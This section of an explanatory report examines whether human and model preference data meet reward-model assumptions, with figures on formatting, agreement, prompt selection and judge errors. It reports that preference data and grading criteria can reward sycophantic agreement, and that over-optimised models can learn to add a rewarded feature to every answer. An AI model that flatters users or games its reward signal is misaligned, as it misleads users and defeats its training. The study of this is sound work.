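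The assumption that most annotators lack any given bias is therefore wrong for formatting, if the designer regards a liking for lists as a bias. Ng and colleagues' theorem requires only that some annotators ignore formatting completely. These estimates can't test that requirement because they are based on a normal distribution of weights, in which practically nobody has a weight of exactly zero. The sign of a weight doesn't matter in the theorem, so the 18% who prefer prose also count as using formatting.

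Movva and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates also don't show that the features cause people's choices. People may, for example, choose answers with more lists only because better answers tend to contain more of them. Annotators' explanations give some support to a causal reading, since 60% mentioned at least one of the features active in the pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. But on average the features achieve only 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance at predicting choices, and only 30% on HH-RLHF. Some of the gap could come from biases that nobody has described yet.

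### Agreement with the user

People might also prefer answers that agree with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three datasets. A language model graded how each response treated the user's claim, on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging it to explicitly endorsing it. The model also judged whether the claim was valid, because agreeing with a correct claim is not flattery.

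| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred response agreed less | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The gaps look small partly because many pairs are tied on agreement. Among pairs in which one response agreed more, people preferred that response 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The first two datasets therefore show about the same preference for agreement, even though their gaps differ.

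Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. For valid factual claims, the gap in favour of agreement was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, it fell to 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and was −2.3 in Community Alignment, but rose to 23.4 in Chatbot Arena. The gap in Chatbot Arena was also larger when the stakes were high (16.3 points) than when they were low (7.8), while in HH-RLHF it was larger when the stakes were low.

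This is the best evidence that a shared bias can be too small to matter, at least in Community Alignment. Each overall gap had the same direction when two other models did the grading. But the comparison doesn't hold the quality or length of the responses constant, so we can't tell how much agreement itself contributes. It also doesn't show how the preference varies between annotators.

A small bias in the data can also grow during training. Lambert warns that over-optimisation makes biases in preference data stronger in the model's behaviour. A feature that adds 0.1 to a response's score changes the winner in few recorded comparisons, but a language model trained on that score can learn to add the feature to every answer.

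People can also share an error because none of them has the necessary information. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but didn't expect them to check many facts. They often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. Lang and colleagues' judges are in a similar position, because they see only a log of what an AI system did. The crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. Some of the disagreement must be noise, so we can't use this figure to measure how much bias the crowdworkers shared.

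### Whether features vary independently

Separating the effects of two features requires overlap, and designers usually try to create it by sampling several answers at random, sometimes from different models. Zhang and colleagues found that this produces little variety in values. Across 60 everyday prompts, sets of four answers sampled from one model contained at least one answer that reflected traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one that put security before self-expression 30% of the time. When they asked a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values", these figures rose to 60% and 53%.

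They then tested whether this affects what a model can learn. A GPT-4o judge relabelled PRISM prompts, always preferring the answer closest to a chosen value. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, expressed that value hardly more often than before fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned on answers written to be diverse beat the original model on that value in around 70% to 90% of comparisons. The judge and its rule were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the answers. This contradicts the assumption of overlap for at least some important features in PRISM.

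But deliberate variety can create new correlations. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasise environmental sustainability have a win rate 34 points lower. Movva and colleagues read examples and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. For example, one user asked for ideas for formal outfits, and an answer recommended renting clothes to help the environment. Annotators probably don't oppose sustainability itself, since 75% of them place themselves in the political centre or on the left. Because the answers that mentioned sustainability were usually off-topic, a reward model could learn to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it.

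There is less evidence on whether length and style vary independently of quality. The datasets record which response people preferred, but they don't include a separate measure of quality unaffected by preferences about length. Kirk and colleagues instructed PRISM's models to limit their answers to 50 words, partly to stop length from influencing the ratings. If the answers stay within that limit, the comparisons are protected from length bias, but the bias is also hard to measure. UltraFeedback has separate ratings for qualities such as truthfulness and instruction-following, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found that these two tend to occur together.

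Formatting has its largest measured effect in Community Alignment, even though one model wrote most of the answers in a fairly consistent style. The style therefore can't be completely uniform, and its consistency doesn't show that the problem is minor. Movva and colleagues did find that Community Alignment's answers differ mainly in content, while PRISM's differ more in style, tone and willingness to answer.

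### Who chooses the prompts

Annotators write their own prompts in HH-RLHF and PRISM, which contradicts the assumption of random assignment. Kirk and colleagues grouped PRISM's opening prompts into 22 topics and found that some annotator characteristics, such as gender and birth region, were associated with topic choice.

Annotators wrote most of the prompts in Community Alignment themselves, but some were pre-written. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) reports that users received a pre-written opening prompt about 2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' figures imply a larger share, since 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each produce at least 25,820 comparisons, or 11% of the total. The two counts may use different units.

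In HelpSteer3-Preference, the people who judge the responses are not the people who wrote the prompts, which come from collections of earlier conversations with chatbots. But Wang and colleagues gave science questions to people with relevant degrees and programming questions to people with software experience. If engineers like terse answers more than other people do, we can't tell from the data whether a preference for terse answers to programming questions comes from the subject or from the engineers. Matching judges to subjects was sensible for accuracy, but it recreates the problem that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe with medical experts.

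Randomising the first prompt wouldn't randomise the rest of a conversation. In PRISM, the model with the highest score in the first turn writes both responses in every later turn, so someone who prefers a blunt model will see only that model's answers after the first turn. In HH-RLHF, the conversation continues from the reply the crowdworker chose. Annotators' preferences thus influence which responses they compare next.

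A designer can avoid this second problem by using only first turns. The first problem may well be manageable in PRISM, because every topic includes prompts from people with different backgrounds. The designer can compare people within a topic and adjust for the characteristics that Kirk and colleagues recorded. The adjustment fails if something they didn't record, such as a person's reason for asking, affects both the prompt and the choice. The designer can check the effect of self-selection directly with Community Alignment's shared prompts. If the estimated preferences are about the same on these as on self-written prompts about similar topics, the effect is probably small.

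### Whether one score per response is enough

The Bradley–Terry model rules out cycles, in which people usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert says that preferences can form cycles when the options are complex, and that they depend on context and framing, but doesn't estimate how often. None of the four datasets can settle the question, because of the way they collect judgements:

- HH-RLHF and HelpSteer3-Preference show two responses at a time, and a cycle needs at least three.
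- PRISM asks for a number for each response, and numbers always have an order.
- Community Alignment asks only for the best of four, which reveals nothing about the other three.

The best indirect evidence for the model comes from Anthropic's early reward models. Those trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated, meaning that responses with a predicted 70% chance of winning won about 70% of the time. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident.

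Good calibration supports using these scores to predict an average pair, but it doesn't rule out cycles. In the earlier example of a cycle with 70% win rates, the best-fitting scores predict 50% for every pair. If the order of the responses is random, the first one wins 50% of the time overall, so the model is perfectly calibrated even though it is wrong about all three pairs.

There is better evidence that scores depend on context. In SHP and Chatbot Arena, flippant jokes raise a response's predicted chance of winning, but in HH-RLHF they lower it. Chatbot Arena's users dislike refusals, which reduce the win rate by 31 points, whereas HH-RLHF's annotators prefer a refusal to an answer that helps with a violent or illegal request. These differences contradict the assumption that responses have a common score across datasets. A reward model trained on a mixture of the datasets, without being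 told which one each comparison came from, has to give a joke or a refusal the same score in all of them. The differences don't show that anyone's preferences are inconsistent, since the datasets involve different people, prompts and instructions.

The reported strength of a preference may depend on who collects it. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators hired by one company mostly rated one response "better" than the other, while annotators hired by another company mostly gave ratings near a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies trained their annotators differently, or that the second group's prompts were easier. If training is the reason, a designer can't assume that the same score means the same strength of preference in both groups.

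Wording might also matter. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) shows that rewording responses without changing their meaning can reverse a reward model's preference, but it assumes that the rewording doesn't change people's preferences.

For many uses, occasional cycles would do little harm. A designer who wants to avoid bad answers needs them to score below good ones, and cycles among good answers wouldn't affect that. To check for cycles, someone could show people all three pairs from sets of three responses, in random order and with other tasks in between. That would take three judgements per set instead of one.

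### Models as judges

Several of the experiments above used UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from GPT-4 instead of human annotators. Wang and colleagues say that GPT-4 improved on low-quality human annotation, but that a reward model trained on its choices learns its mistakes too. GPT-4 judged 86.0% of RewardBench comparisons correctly. It also tends to rate its own answers, and those of models trained to imitate it, higher than other answers.

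Such errors can go unnoticed if the test contains the same errors. Wang and colleagues point out that RewardBench uses GPT-4's judgments as the correct answers for some of its difficult chat questions. A reward model trained on GPT-4's choices can therefore gain points by repeating GPT-4's errors.

Using several models as judges helps only if they make different errors. Suppose three judges all choose the wrong response in the same 15% of pairs, perhaps because the wrong response is longer. On the remaining pairs, each judge is right 94% of the time and their errors are independent. Each judge's true accuracy is about 80%, but any two agree on 90% of pairs, so a reliability model that assumes independent errors would estimate each judge's accuracy at 95%. A majority vote would correct many of the independent errors but none of the shared ones.

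UltraFeedback can't show how common such errors are, because it has only one judge. One reason to expect some is that models give similar answers. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 21 models' answers to everyday English prompts leaned towards the same values and matched only 41% of people's expressed preferences. The study looked at what models write, however, and their judgements might vary more.

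The other reason is that developers may give different models the same instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to turn values such as empathy and social harmony into grading criteria, and searched for 20 values likely to make a judge reward flattery. They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the resulting grades. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often when the criteria emphasised the value than when they suppressed it. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The researchers trained only one model and selected the values to find a problem, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect usually is. But if the criteria reward agreement, replacing the judge with another model may not help.

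Some of this section's evidence about human biases also came from model judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to grade agreement, and Movva and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to compare features across datasets. If different graders all misread polite disagreement as agreement, using more of them wouldn't correct the estimates. A large error is less likely because the agreement grader matched human labels on about 92% of 299 examples and did about as well on 99 more examples labeled by five experts.

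To find out whether shared errors matter, a designer can have several models judge the same pairs, compare their choices with trusted human answers, and count how often the models are wrong together. If two models are each wrong on 20% of pairs and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 4%. Combining their votes is justified if the measured rate is close to 4%, but the second model adds almost nothing if the rate is close to 20%.
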